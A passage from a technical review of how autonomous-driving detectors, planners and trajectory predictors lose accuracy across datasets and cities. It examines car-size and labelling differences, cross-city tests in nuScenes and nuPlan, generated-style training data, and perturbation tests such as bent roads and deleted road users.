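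Removing anchors does not remove the problem. CenterPoint has no anchors and predicts size directly, but the Waymo-trained version scored only 13.9 on KITTI.

### Width causes the most trouble

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, measured the errors in each dimension separately. They calculated AP three times, each time counting a box as correct if it overlapped the real car by at least 0.85 along one dimension. The results for Waymo-trained detectors on KITTI, at medium difficulty, were:

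| Detector | Length AP | Width AP | Height AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 54.2 | 13.3 | 73.2 |
| SECOND-IoU | 43.0 | 10.9 | 55.3 |
| TransFusion-L | 50.0 | 15.7 | 70.7 |

A KITTI-trained PV-RCNN scores between 75 and 79 on all three, so width is not inherently harder to predict. The result is surprising because the sensor usually captures the full width of a car ahead but little of its length.

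Zhang, Lee and colleagues attribute the result partly to the size differences between the datasets. Waymo's average car is 30% wider than KITTI's, but only 23% longer and 17% taller. They also found similar errors in metres for length and width, and the same error matters more for width because it is the smaller dimension. For an average KITTI car, the 0.85 threshold allows a centred box to be up to 69 cm too long but only 29 cm too wide. If a detector predicted Waymo's average size for that car, it would fail on length and width but narrowly pass on height.

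From Waymo to nuScenes, the pattern reverses. PV-RCNN scores 28.9 for width, 23.9 for length and 24.2 for height, although the cars again differ most in width. The paper attributes this to the sparse nuScenes lidar, which returns too few points to judge length and height well.

### Larger cars or looser boxes

All these corrections rely on labelled boxes, and a dataset's boxes can be larger because its cars are larger or because its annotators leave more space around them. Soum-Fontez and colleagues mention both possibilities. Heylen, De Wolf and colleagues (2021) report in *MonoCInIS* that boxes are very tight in the German datasets KITTI and Cityscapes 3D, but wider in nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft. The German datasets therefore have both smaller cars and tighter boxes, so comparing them with the others cannot separate the two causes. Wang and colleagues, however, found that most boxes fit tightly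 around the lidar points in all five datasets, and they attribute the size differences to the cars.

Their own sales figures give some support to the labelling explanation. Cars sold in the United States were on average 75 cm longer, 26 cm taller and 14 cm wider than those sold in Germany. The labelled boxes differ between KITTI and the other four datasets by similar amounts in length (78 cm) and height (20 cm), but by 37 cm in width. The average Waymo box is also 18 cm wider than the average car sold in the United States, although it is 35 cm shorter. Looser boxes could explain the extra width. Waymo's single vehicle class cannot easily explain it, because that should increase the average length too.

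The comparison is imperfect because the sales figures cover four recent years and whole countries, while KITTI dates from 2011 and each dataset covers only a few cities. Still, the extra width greatly affects the scores. When Wang and colleagues used the sales figures for statistical normalization from KITTI to Waymo, AP rose only to 22.9, a share of 19% instead of 67%. If the sales figures fairly represent the real cars, much of the apparent effect of car size between these two datasets comes from how annotators draw boxes.

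This would also help explain why width causes the most trouble. If a detector draws too wide a box even when both sides of a car are visible, it may have learned Waymo's labelling style correctly. Its low score on KITTI would then reflect a difference in labelling rules, and new training data with smaller cars would not fix it. The score also would not show that the detector is unsafe on German roads, since a slightly wider box mostly makes the self-driving car keep more distance.

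Annotators' instructions can affect box size in other ways. For *Cityscapes 3D* (2020), annotators started with a preset size for each type of vehicle and then adjusted the box, so the box may keep some of the preset dimensions when the vehicle's far side is hidden. Sanchez and colleagues note that Waymo's pedestrian boxes leave out large objects that people carry.

Datasets also define classes differently, which can change the average size of a "car" even if the traffic is the same. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, for example, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. This mismatch can also turn a well-placed box into a false positive, which resizing cannot correct. *An Empirical Study on Knowledge Transfer under Domain and Label Shifts* (2026) measured the effect of class definitions on lidar object classification by keeping a Waymo-trained network fixed and training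 only a final layer on nuScenes. Classes that nuScenes splits more finely than Waymo had consistently lower accuracy than classes with unchanged definitions.

Researchers could test this directly by comparing the boxes for one common car model in two datasets. The real car is the same size in both, so any consistent difference must come from the labels. They could also have one team relabel a sample of Waymo cars under KITTI's rules, then repeat the true-size substitution with the new boxes.

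### The age of the detectors

Most of these results come from detectors introduced between 2018 and 2020, including SECOND, PIXOR, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN. TransFusion-L, from 2022, predicts boxes with a transformer instead of anchors. Zhang, Lee and colleagues still found that it scored much lower on KITTI after training on Waymo (26.9) than after training on KITTI (59.6).

*Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026) still cites Wang and colleagues as evidence that size causes much of the cross-dataset drop, and therefore accounts for size when handling trucks and pedestrians. It also describes SECOND and PV-RCNN as widely used. However, no one appears to have published a repeat of the true-size substitution on a detector from 2025 or 2026. Newer detectors that train on several datasets at once are exposed to a wider range of cars and labelling styles,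 so the 79% for PointRCNN from KITTI to Waymo may not apply to them.

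## Comparing cities recorded with the same sensors

To isolate the effect of location, testers can train a model on one city in a dataset and test it on another city in the same dataset. This avoids the differences in lidars and annotators that complicate comparing KITTI with Waymo, so the remaining drop in performance comes from the change of city. The usual choice is nuScenes, which *SV-WAM* (2026) describes as 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with one arrangement of six synchronized cameras.

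Cities recorded with the same sensors still differ in many shift factors. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. Road layout, buildings, vegetation, signs, weather and the mix of vehicles also differ, and recording hours may too. A tester can sometimes remove one of these differences, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) does by mirroring Singapore's map so that traffic keeps right. This is harder with camera images because mirroring them also reverses the writing on signs.

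### Boston to Singapore and back

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) present a training method meant to help driving models transfer between cities. They tested it on VAD-T and SparseDrive-S, which plan a path from camera images. The planning error is the average distance between the planned positions over the next three seconds and the positions the human driver reached. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user. The table shows both models without the new method, before and after further training on labelled data from the test city.

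| Model | Transfer | Error, untouched (m) | Error, fine-tuned (m) | Collisions, untouched | Collisions, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-T | Boston to Singapore | 1.245 | 1.193 | 0.430% | 0.263% |
| VAD-T | Singapore to Boston | 1.157 | 1.105 | 0.224% | 0.190% |
| SparseDrive-S | Boston to Singapore | 0.904 | 0.544 | 0.174% | 0.114% |
| SparseDrive-S | Singapore to Boston | 1.014 | 0.671 | 0.241% | 0.122% |

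The paper gives no score for either model in its own training city and none for a model trained on the test city alone, so we can't calculate the source drop or the exact mismatch loss. The fine-tuned model is the nearest substitute. SparseDrive-S loses 0.36 m relative to it in Singapore and 0.34 m in Boston, while VAD-T loses only 0.05 m in each.

VAD-T's small loss probably reflects weak fine-tuning rather than an easy transfer. When Yasarla and colleagues used their own method for both the Boston training and the adaptation to Singapore, VAD-T's error fell from 1.178 to 0.946 m. The loss is then 0.23 m, more than four times as large, for the same model and cities.

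These results don't establish which direction is harder. The paper repeats the test on only the scenes where the car has to turn, and every Singapore-to-Boston figure there is identical to the one for the full test, to three decimals, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The paper also reports results under an older evaluation protocol, in which VAD-T does worse in Boston (0.86 m) than in Singapore (0.78 m), the reverse of the order above.

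Planning error is also a rough measure of how well a model interprets streets in a new city. In the same paper's results on the full nuScenes validation set, AD-MLP, a planner that uses the car's own motion and no cameras, has an error of 0.66 m, against 0.65 m for SparseDrive-S. AD-MLP's collision rate is twice as high, at 0.28% against 0.14%. Much of the recorded driving is simple enough to predict from the car's current motion, so a model can misinterpret an unfamiliar street without its planning error rising much.

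A lower error also does not guarantee better driving. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three of the four cities in the nuPlan dataset and tested it on the fourth. With Singapore held out, the error, measured as the largest sideways displacement of the planned path, fell from 8.64 to 5.60 m on average. But when the planner controlled a car in nuPlan's simulator, its driving score fell from 0.858 to 0.598.

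### Three districts of one city

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on Boston data and reported its results separately for three districts of Singapore.

| Test location | Planning error (m) | Increase over Boston (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01% |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.45 | 0.45% |
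| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.47 | 0.10% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 0.71 | 0.51% |

Traffic keeps left in all three districts, so the side of the road can't by itself explain why the planning error rises by 0.71 m in Holland Village and only 0.45 m in One-North. Planning error and collision rate also rank the districts differently. One-North and Queenstown have almost the same planning error, but the collision rate in One-North is more than four times as high. Singapore therefore can't be treated as a single shift factor with a single effect. A score for the whole city is an average that depends on how many scenes the fleet recorded in each district.

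The same correction also works better in some districts than in others. Fang, Cui and colleagues updated a few of the model's parameters, without using labels, as it processed each drive. This removed 36% of the added planning error in One-North, 21% in Queenstown and 10% in Holland Village.

The collision rates are based on few events. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples across both cities. If half are from Boston, one planned collision at one of the three time points averaged in the rate would give about 0.01%. One or two more would double or triple the Boston rate, so "fifty times as many collisions in Holland Village" would be a fragile claim.

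The comparison lacks a Singapore-trained model tested in the same districts, so we can't divide the added error into difficulty loss and mismatch loss. We can't use the fine-tuned score of 0.544 m from Yasarla and colleagues instead, because the training or evaluation must differ between the two papers. Their Boston-trained SparseDrive-S averages 0.904 m over Singapore, which is below all three district scores, and an average over these districts can't be lower than every one of them.

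### A new city or just new streets

The Boston baseline error of 0.61 m may be too low. The standard nuScenes split puts some drives on a street in the training set and others on the same street in the test set, so a model can memorize the street's layout instead of inferring it from the images. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, retrained SparseDrive on a nuScenes split that keeps both cities in training but tests on streets the model has never seen. Its planning error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%.

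New streets in familiar cities thus added 0.15 m, between a fifth and a third of the increases in the Singapore districts. The collision rate of 0.79% is higher than in any of those districts. The comparison is rough, since the two papers may evaluate collisions differently and the new test streets may be harder than the old ones. Still, it suggests that part of the apparent effect of changing cities arises because the model can no longer rely on streets it memorized.

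A test on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from nuPlan recordings, has a better baseline. The model plans four seconds of driving, and a short simulation scores the plan from 0 to 100 for safety, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Poh and colleagues trained models with and without the Pittsburgh scenes and tested both on the same scenes, so scene difficulty can't explain a difference in their scores.

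| Model | Pittsburgh score, trained with Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh score, trained without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 85.8 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| LTF | 79.4 | 68.8 | 10.6 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 55.4 | 52.1 | 3.3 |

Removing Pittsburgh also removed 9% of the training data, but scores in the other cities fell by less than one point, so the smaller training set explains little of the loss in Pittsburgh. Ego-MLP can't recognize streets, so its 3.3-point loss presumably reflects local driving habits such as typical speeds.

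Even here, the training data that included Pittsburgh covered many of the test streets. In a separate comparison, Poh and colleagues kept Pittsburgh in both training sets but changed which of its streets were included. On Pittsburgh test scenes where only one training set included an earlier drive through the same spot, DiffusionDrive scored 16.1 points lower when trained without that drive. Where neither set included one, the difference was 2.7 points. Training on other Pittsburgh streets evidently did little to make up for the missing drives.

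By contrast, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) argue in *Driving on Memory* that models do not overfit to locations. They also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, but their model, DrivoR, did not get worse on a version of the benchmark that adds re-rendered views from beside the recorded path. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes, where remembering the usual path may help more, and they did not repeat the Pittsburgh test with DrivoR. However, DrivoR lost 3.4 points in their comparison of streets across all four cities, so the use of different models can't fully explain the different results.

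Löwens and colleagues show how useful knowledge of a place can be. When they replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from earlier drives near the same spot, it still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. But DrivoR received those features as input, so the result doesn't measure how much an ordinary model stores about a place during training.

To separate the effect of a new city from that of new streets, a tester needs a model trained on streets in the target city that are not in the test. The effect of the city is the difference between this model's test results and those of the source-trained model.

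### Changing only how a city looks

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) isolates appearance by using a generator to redraw Singapore's streets to look like Boston's. It makes this swap in the training data, in four steps.

1. For each Singapore scene, the method projects the mapped lanes and the labelled 3D boxes into each camera's view. The resulting outlines fix the road layout and the position of every road user.
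2. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, writes captions for unlabelled Boston images. The captions capture features such as buildings, vegetation and light.
3. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, fills in the Singapore outlines in the style of a Boston caption. The original labels still apply because the objects have not moved.
4. The driving model trains on the generated images, then on real Singapore images, and is tested in Boston.

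The generated streets look like Boston but keep Singapore's left-hand traffic and junctions. Qian and colleagues tested three models: StreamPETR for detection, Cross-View Transformer for segmentation (labelling each part of a top-down map) and UniAD for planning. As a control, they also generated images using Singapore captions.

| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (IoU, %) | Planning error (m) | Collision rate |
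|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 | 0.442% |
| Real Singapore + generated, Singapore style | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 | 0.436% |
| Real Singapore + generated, Boston style | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 | 0.350% |
| Real Singapore and Boston | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 | 0.373% |

The Boston-style images close 46% of the gap to full training in detection mAP, 23% in segmentation IoU and 35% in planning error. The remaining gaps are 3.4 mAP, 25.2 points of IoU and 0.11 m. The collision rate is lower than with full training. The images close 87% of the detection gap when it is measured by the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with how accurately the detector estimates each object's position, size, heading and motion.

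These shares include the effect of training on more images as well as the effect of style. The Singapore-style run separates the two. In detection, extra images in the Singapore style add 1.06 mAP and the change to Boston style adds another 1.82, so style accounts for 63% of the gain and 29% of the gap to full training. In segmentation, style accounts for 64% of the gain but only 15% of the gap.

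For planning, the generated Singapore-style images raise the error by 0.124 m. Changing them to Boston style then lowers it by 0.185 m, more than the whole gap of 0.174 m. As with the re-rendered camera views, the generated images seem to add some error, which hides part of the benefit of the style change. We don't know that this added error is the same in both styles, so we can't attribute the entire gap to style.

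The lower collision rate is weak evidence for an effect of style. Ordinary image augmentation gave almost the same rate (0.353%) as the Boston-style images. Halving the labelled training data lowered CityGen's rate further, to 0.333%, which suggests differences this small are within the noise.

"Style" still combines several factors, because a caption can describe weather and time of day as well as architecture. Qian and colleagues also don't state which images the generator was trained on. If those images included Boston, some of Boston's appearance could have entered the Singapore-style images, and the control would understate the effect of style.

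The full-training reference uses 28,130 real samples against 12,435 for Singapore alone, so the gap includes the effect of more than twice as much real data. The model may also have memorized Boston's streets, which would matter most for segmentation. When Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive on new streets, its road-mapping accuracy fell from 55.1 to 22.3, while its detection score fell only from 41.8 to 32.8. Changing the style of Singapore images can't teach a model the layout of Boston's streets, so some of the remaining 25-point gap in segmentation may have nothing to do with how well the style transfer works.

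### Equal amounts of data, one difference

Like a target-trained baseline, a training-data swap needs equal amounts of training data and a fixed test. It also needs two training sets that differ only in the named property, the same model design, and the same number of training steps.

Using training sets of equal size is not enough to isolate the effect of geography. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) trained two models to predict traffic movements, one on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan and the other on 63,000 drawn at random from nuPlan and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. On held-out Argoverse 2 scenarios, the mixed set reduced the average prediction error by 16.5%, from 0.273 to 0.228. Jaiswal attributes this to geographic diversity.

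But the pool held about 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios and 63,000 from nuPlan, so roughly three quarters of the mixed set came from the dataset used for the test. The swap changed how many places the model had seen and how familiar it was with the test cities and the data format. A model trained on all 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios scored worse, at 0.264, which would support diversity as the explanation, but this was a single run whose training became unstable. The error is also measured in each model's own internal representation, so two models' scores may not be on the same scale.

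Li, Javanmardi and colleagues give a cleaner example on a smaller scale. They adapted a planner to new areas of Japan, using the same 20 target scenes and 500 training steps in each run, with or without scenes from the original areas. Before adaptation, the planner's lateral deviation averaged 12.4 m. Training on the target scenes alone reduced this to 4.0 m in the best case, while adding the original scenes gave 6.9 m. The target scenes therefore caused the improvement, while the original scenes mainly kept the planner from getting worse in the original areas.

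To compare Boston and Singapore, a tester could train one model on all 12,435 Singapore training samples and another on an equal number from Boston, matched for weather and time of day. Samples half a second apart are nearly identical, so the two sets should also contain similar numbers of separate drives and streets. The tester would train each model several times and test it on Singapore streets that neither model had seen. The difference between their scores would be the mismatch loss for the city as a whole. To isolate appearance, the tester could instead compare CityGen's two generated sets, which have the same layouts but different captions.

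When an exact match is impossible, a model that can't detect the property being tested can serve as a control. The two training sets in Poh and colleagues' comparison of streets are similar in size, with 85,109 and 83,945 scenes, but the second contains a larger share from Singapore. On 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on, DiffusionDrive lost 6.1 points with the second set and the sensor-free Ego-MLP lost 1.5. Ego-MLP's loss gives a rough estimate of the effect of the change in composition. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where the first training set included a drive through the same spot and 0.7 where it did not. A general difference between the two sets should have lowered the score in both cases.

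## Separating road layout, behaviour and data format in trajectory prediction

Trajectory prediction forecasts where road users will be over the next few seconds. The model receives each road user's track (its recent positions and speeds) and a map of the lanes, much as the planner PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects. It receives no images or lidar points, so darkness or a lower camera can affect it only through errors in the tracks. That leaves four main candidate causes of a drop in performance across domains: road shape, road users' behaviour, the mix of scenarios in the dataset, and the data format, which covers track length, sampling rate and map detail.

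A car at a junction may turn or go straight, so most models output several possible paths, usually six. The final displacement error is the distance in metres between the predicted and real positions at the end of the forecast. The average displacement error is the mean distance over the whole forecast. Evaluators usually score the best path. Lower errors are better, so here the mismatch loss is the source-trained model's error minus the target-trained model's error.

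### Giving two datasets one format

Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are two of the largest public datasets. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave both datasets the same settings before testing transfer. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) did the same for these two datasets and nuScenes, but with different settings from those Yao, Yan and colleagues used.

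| Setting | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Yao and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past track | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Future to predict | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s | 6 s |
| Lane boundaries | yes | not at junctions | removed | kept |
| Spacing of map points | 0.2 to 2 m | about 0.5 m | unchanged | 0.5 m |

Both datasets record ten positions a second, so the sampling rate needs no correction.

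The transfer scores below all come from harmonised data, so they show the gap that remains, not how much the common format removed. Comparing scores before and after harmonisation is difficult because a model built for 5 s of past track can't run on 1.1 s without changes. Yao and colleagues checked the effect within one dataset by retraining two models, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, on harmonised Argoverse 2 data. The errors were almost the same as with the original format. Lane boundaries and junction labels therefore matter little within that dataset, though they could matter more in transfer.

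In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) then trained the models on Waymo data, which completes the table of training and test datasets. EP-F and EP-Q are two versions of their own small model, which represents tracks and lanes as smooth curves. The table gives final displacement errors in metres for the best of six predicted paths.

| Model | Argoverse 2 to itself | Argoverse 2 to Waymo | Waymo to itself | Waymo to Argoverse 2 | Mismatch loss on Waymo | Mismatch loss on Argoverse 2 |
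|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.701 | 1.016 | 0.696 | 1.212 | 0.320 | 0.511 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.792 | 1.537 | 0.829 | 1.369 | 0.708 | 0.577 |
| EP-F | 0.865 | 1.379 | 0.825 | 1.333 | 0.554 | 0.468 |
| EP-Q | 0.922 | 1.150 | 0.802 | 1.196 | 0.348 | 0.274 |

EP-Q loses about the same accuracy in either direction between Waymo and Argoverse 2 when it is compared with a version trained on the test dataset. When it may give only one path, its average error is 0.303 m higher going from Waymo to Argoverse 2 and 0.318 m higher in the other direction. Yao and colleagues instead compared each model's error on the new dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on. By that measure, error rises by 0.643 m from Waymo to Argoverse 2 and falls by 0.022 m in the other direction. They had expected the larger Waymo dataset to produce models that transfer better, and were surprised to find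 that they generalized poorly. The apparent asymmetry comes from the difference in difficulty between the datasets, since EP-Q's error is 0.821 m when trained and tested on Waymo and 1.161 m when trained and tested on Argoverse 2.

In the table, three of the four models have a smaller mismatch loss when moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2. QCNet is the exception, but it ran out of memory on Waymo's detailed maps, so the team had to limit how many road users and map elements it processed. The comparison still isn't perfectly balanced, because the Waymo-trained models had more than twice as many training examples and learned to predict 4.1 s ahead, while the Argoverse-trained ones learned to predict 6 s ahead.

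The common format itself may have made Waymo easier. The makers of both datasets searched their recordings for interesting moments, such as a car braking or turning. Waymo's original task starts predicting after 1.1 s, but the harmonised one starts after 5 s, by which time the interesting moment may already be in the past track. To test this, Yao and colleagues compared each road user's real movement with what it would have been at constant velocity:

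**d** = (**p**_end − **p**_start) **R**_start / (|**v**_start| × 4.1 s)

Here **p** is position, **v** is velocity, and **R** rotates the movement into the road user's own forward and sideways directions. A value of (1, 0) means the road user continued straight ahead at the same speed. The values spread more widely around (1, 0) when prediction starts at 1.1 s than at 5 s, so the setting with the longer past track also has an easier prediction task.

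Changing the track length thus also changed the scenario mix. *SHARP* (2026) avoids this in its Argoverse 2 tests by fixing the prediction time and forecast length and varying only how much past data the model receives. Even after harmonisation, Waymo's lane segments are longer and its tracks less noisy. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still lists inconsistent datasets as a major obstacle to measuring generalization.

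### Scenario mix and place

Feng and colleagues also looked at the amount of data and the mix of scenarios. Their main score adds a penalty of (1 − *p*)² to the final displacement error, where *p* is the probability the model gave to its best path. With all available training data, the AutoBot model has a mismatch loss of 0.72 from Waymo to Argoverse 2 and 1.96 in the other direction. With 30,000 training samples from each dataset, the losses are 1.14 and 1.85. The difference between the two directions shrinks from 1.24 to 0.71, so the amount of data accounts for roughly two fifths of the original difference.

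They attribute Waymo's remaining advantage to its variety. Waymo has about twice the share of turns that Argoverse 2 and nuScenes have. It also has fewer easy scenes, which they identify by using a Kalman filter, a simple method that extrapolates past motion. About 24% of Waymo's tracks fall in the easiest category, against 46% in Argoverse 2.

A test on nuScenes fits this explanation. When the team trained the model MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone, its error fell from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight driving. For stationary vehicles it rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23. But the combined training set is about 60 times larger, and rare manoeuvres probably benefit most from extra data of any kind. Separating the effect of dataset size from that of the share of turns would require training sets of equal size with different shares of turns.

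Feng and colleagues held the data format constant by training AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan. The table reports the same error metric as above.

| Trained on | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Mismatch losses between cities with the same data format and annotation range from 0.5 to 2.5. Between datasets, with 30,000 samples each, they range from 1.0 to 3.7. A change of city can therefore cause a loss as large as many of those between datasets.

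The Singapore-trained model has the highest average error, which Feng and colleagues attribute to left-hand traffic. Left-hand traffic can't fully explain the gaps between cities, because the Boston-trained model degrades more in Pittsburgh (1.7) than in Singapore (1.3), although traffic keeps right in both Boston and Pittsburgh.

### Bending the road in recorded scenes

Cities differ in both road shape and behaviour, so a one-factor test has to change the road alone. An early example is Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, who used the first Argoverse dataset. They set the *x* axis along the car's direction of travel and moved each map point sideways:

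(*x*, *y*) → (*x*, *y* + *f*(*x* − 5 m))

The function *f* is zero for negative inputs, so the road is unchanged up to 5 m ahead of the car. Beyond that, *f* produces a single bend, two opposite bends or a wavy road. For the wavy road, *f*(*x*) = γ₁(1 − cos 2πγ₂*x*), where γ₁ sets the size of the waves and γ₂ sets how close together they are.

A car can take a sharp bend only up to a certain speed. The team calculated this limit as √(μ*gR*), where μ = 0.7 is the friction coefficient, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *R* is the radius of the tightest bend, and slowed the car's past track if it exceeded the limit. For each scene and model, they tried up to 60 versions of the road and kept the one that sent the most predicted points off the road.

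| Model | Scenes with an off-road point, original | Scenes with an off-road point, altered | Predicted points off the road, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lane follower stays on the road, which shows that the altered roads are drivable. Bahari and colleagues suggest that in ordinary scenes a model can predict most of what the car will do from its past track, so it can score well while making little use of the map. The altered bend begins after the past track ends, and only the map shows it.

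These percentages come from a search for the worst road, so they don't estimate how much road shape contributes to the drop in a particular city. With the mildest bends, LaneGCN leaves the road in only 8% of scenes. Attributing the drop to road shape would require bends that match those of the target city. Bahari and colleagues found real places in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico that resemble their altered roads and where LaneGCN also fails, but this does not show how common such places are.

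HPTR, a newer model, has the same problem. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied the same three alterations to Argoverse 2 and found that 66% of HPTR's predicted paths contained an off-road point. The rate was 1.0% for the paper's own model, which uses the road boundaries to guide its predictions. The paper attributes the few remaining errors to the smoothing of those boundaries. Such a model stays on the road largely by design, so its low off-road rate is little evidence that it predicts what drivers would actually do on the altered roads.

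### When the recorded future is no longer the right answer

Bahari and colleagues count off-road points because leaving the road is a clear sign that a model has failed to account for the scene. The usual displacement error would be misleading on an altered road because the recorded driver was following the original one. Bending the recorded future trajectory along with the road keeps it in its lane, but it also keeps the speed the driver chose for a straight road. On a real bend, the driver might brake, move towards the outside of the lane or let an oncoming car pass first.

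The past track has the same problem. A driver who can see a bend 5 m ahead has usually begun to slow down and steer. Lowering the speed to the physical maximum makes the scene possible, but people normally take bends well below that limit. Some of the off-road predictions may therefore be reasonable, given a past track that shows no sign of an approaching bend.

Counting off-road points also misses mistakes in predictions that stay on the road, such as a wrong speed or the abrupt lane change that Bahari and colleagues show. Scoring predictions is no easier when testers edit the tracks themselves. In an example from *Stay on Track* (2023), a tester makes a car swerve within its lane, and predicting that it will enter the opposite lane could well be reasonable.

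The problem is smaller for edits that should not change the correct future, such as deleting a parked car far from the road.

### Deleting road users that should not matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked people to watch Waymo recordings and mark every road user that influenced the self-driving car. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if any one of them marked it. On average, 13% were relevant. The team then deleted the others and compared the predictions for the self-driving car before and after.

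| Model | Average error, original (m) | Average error, after deletion (m) | Average change per scene, ignoring sign (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 |

The average error rises by only 3% to 6%, but the error in a single scene changes by 26% to 38% of the original average. For MultiPath++, deletion improves the prediction in 43% of scenes, and these gains cancel most of the losses. The average change is the relevant figure for attributing a drop between two datasets, and its small size suggests that a difference in the number of irrelevant road users would explain little of the drop, at least for these models. The per-scene change matters more for safety, because a car can fail in one scene even if it does better in another.

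The number of deleted road users has a large effect. Across models, deleting all the irrelevant road users changes the error by 0.131 m on average, but deleting only as many of them as there are relevant road users changes it by 0.051 m. Deleting the relevant ones changes it by 0.145 m, though the recorded future may no longer be correct without them. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes are rare in training, and that models may use other cars to infer where the road is. In some scenes, the predictions did not follow the mapped road layout after the deletion. Deleting cars may therefore remove information about layout as well as behaviour.

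Even these edits can produce an invalid future. In a queue, the labellers had to mark only the car directly in front. If that car brakes because of the one ahead of it, removing the one ahead leaves it braking for no reason. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) also objects that people judged road users one at a time, while the test removes them in groups. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lets the car go.

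*Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) instead estimates each road user's influence with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding that road user over all possible orders of adding them. In the two-pedestrian example, each pedestrian would receive half of the effect. The values measure influence on the model's prediction, which may differ from influence on the real driver.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) uses the Waymo labels to create separate training and test domains. The test set is the 15% of scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, with those road users deleted. The model trains on the remaining scenes, unedited. A drop in performance on the test set could come from the deletion or from other unusual features of crowded scenes, such as complex junctions. Testing the same model on the crowded scenes before deletion would separate the two effects.

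### Learning a new city from its map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* takes another approach with a method called NOMAD, which gives a model the new city's map but no examples of how people drive there. NOMAD is used for planning instead of prediction, but unlike the camera-based planners tested across cities, its policy (the model that chooses each car's movements) receives only positions, speeds, goals and map data.

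The policy first learns to imitate human drivers in one city. NOMAD then places simulated cars on the new city's map, using approximate speed limits and traffic density, and copies of the policy drive all of them. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. Another penalty keeps the policy close to the human driving it learned first.

Success is the share of goals that cars reach within 9 s. Realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how closely speeds, distances to other cars and positions on the road match those of human drivers in the new city. The ranges cover several saved versions of the adapted policy, because the versions with the highest success tend to be less realistic.

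| Transfer | Success before | Success after | Realism before | Realism after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 42.3% | 87.3–94.3% | 0.680 | 0.757–0.770 |
| Singapore to Boston | 36.7% | 72.4–88.5% | 0.659 | 0.729–0.740 |

When transferred from Singapore to Pittsburgh, the adapted policy has a success rate of 79.6% to 86.2% and a realism score of 0.719 to 0.730, both well above those of the unadapted policy.

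These gains are too large to come from the map alone. A policy that imitates human drivers in Singapore succeeds there 55.5% of the time, so the Boston policy's mismatch loss is 13.2 points. NOMAD adds at least 45.0 points, more than three times that loss. Like mixed-density training for lidar detectors, NOMAD improves the model in general, in this case by giving it a great deal of practice.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* includes a control in which the Boston policy practised on Boston's roads in much the same way as NOMAD practised on Singapore's. This also improved the policy's results in Singapore, but its success levelled off far below NOMAD's and its realism hardly rose. Practice on the target city's map therefore matters. The control isn't exact, because it used recorded starting positions in Boston while NOMAD generated its own in Singapore. NOMAD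 also practised on the same Singapore road network used in the test, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with those streets.

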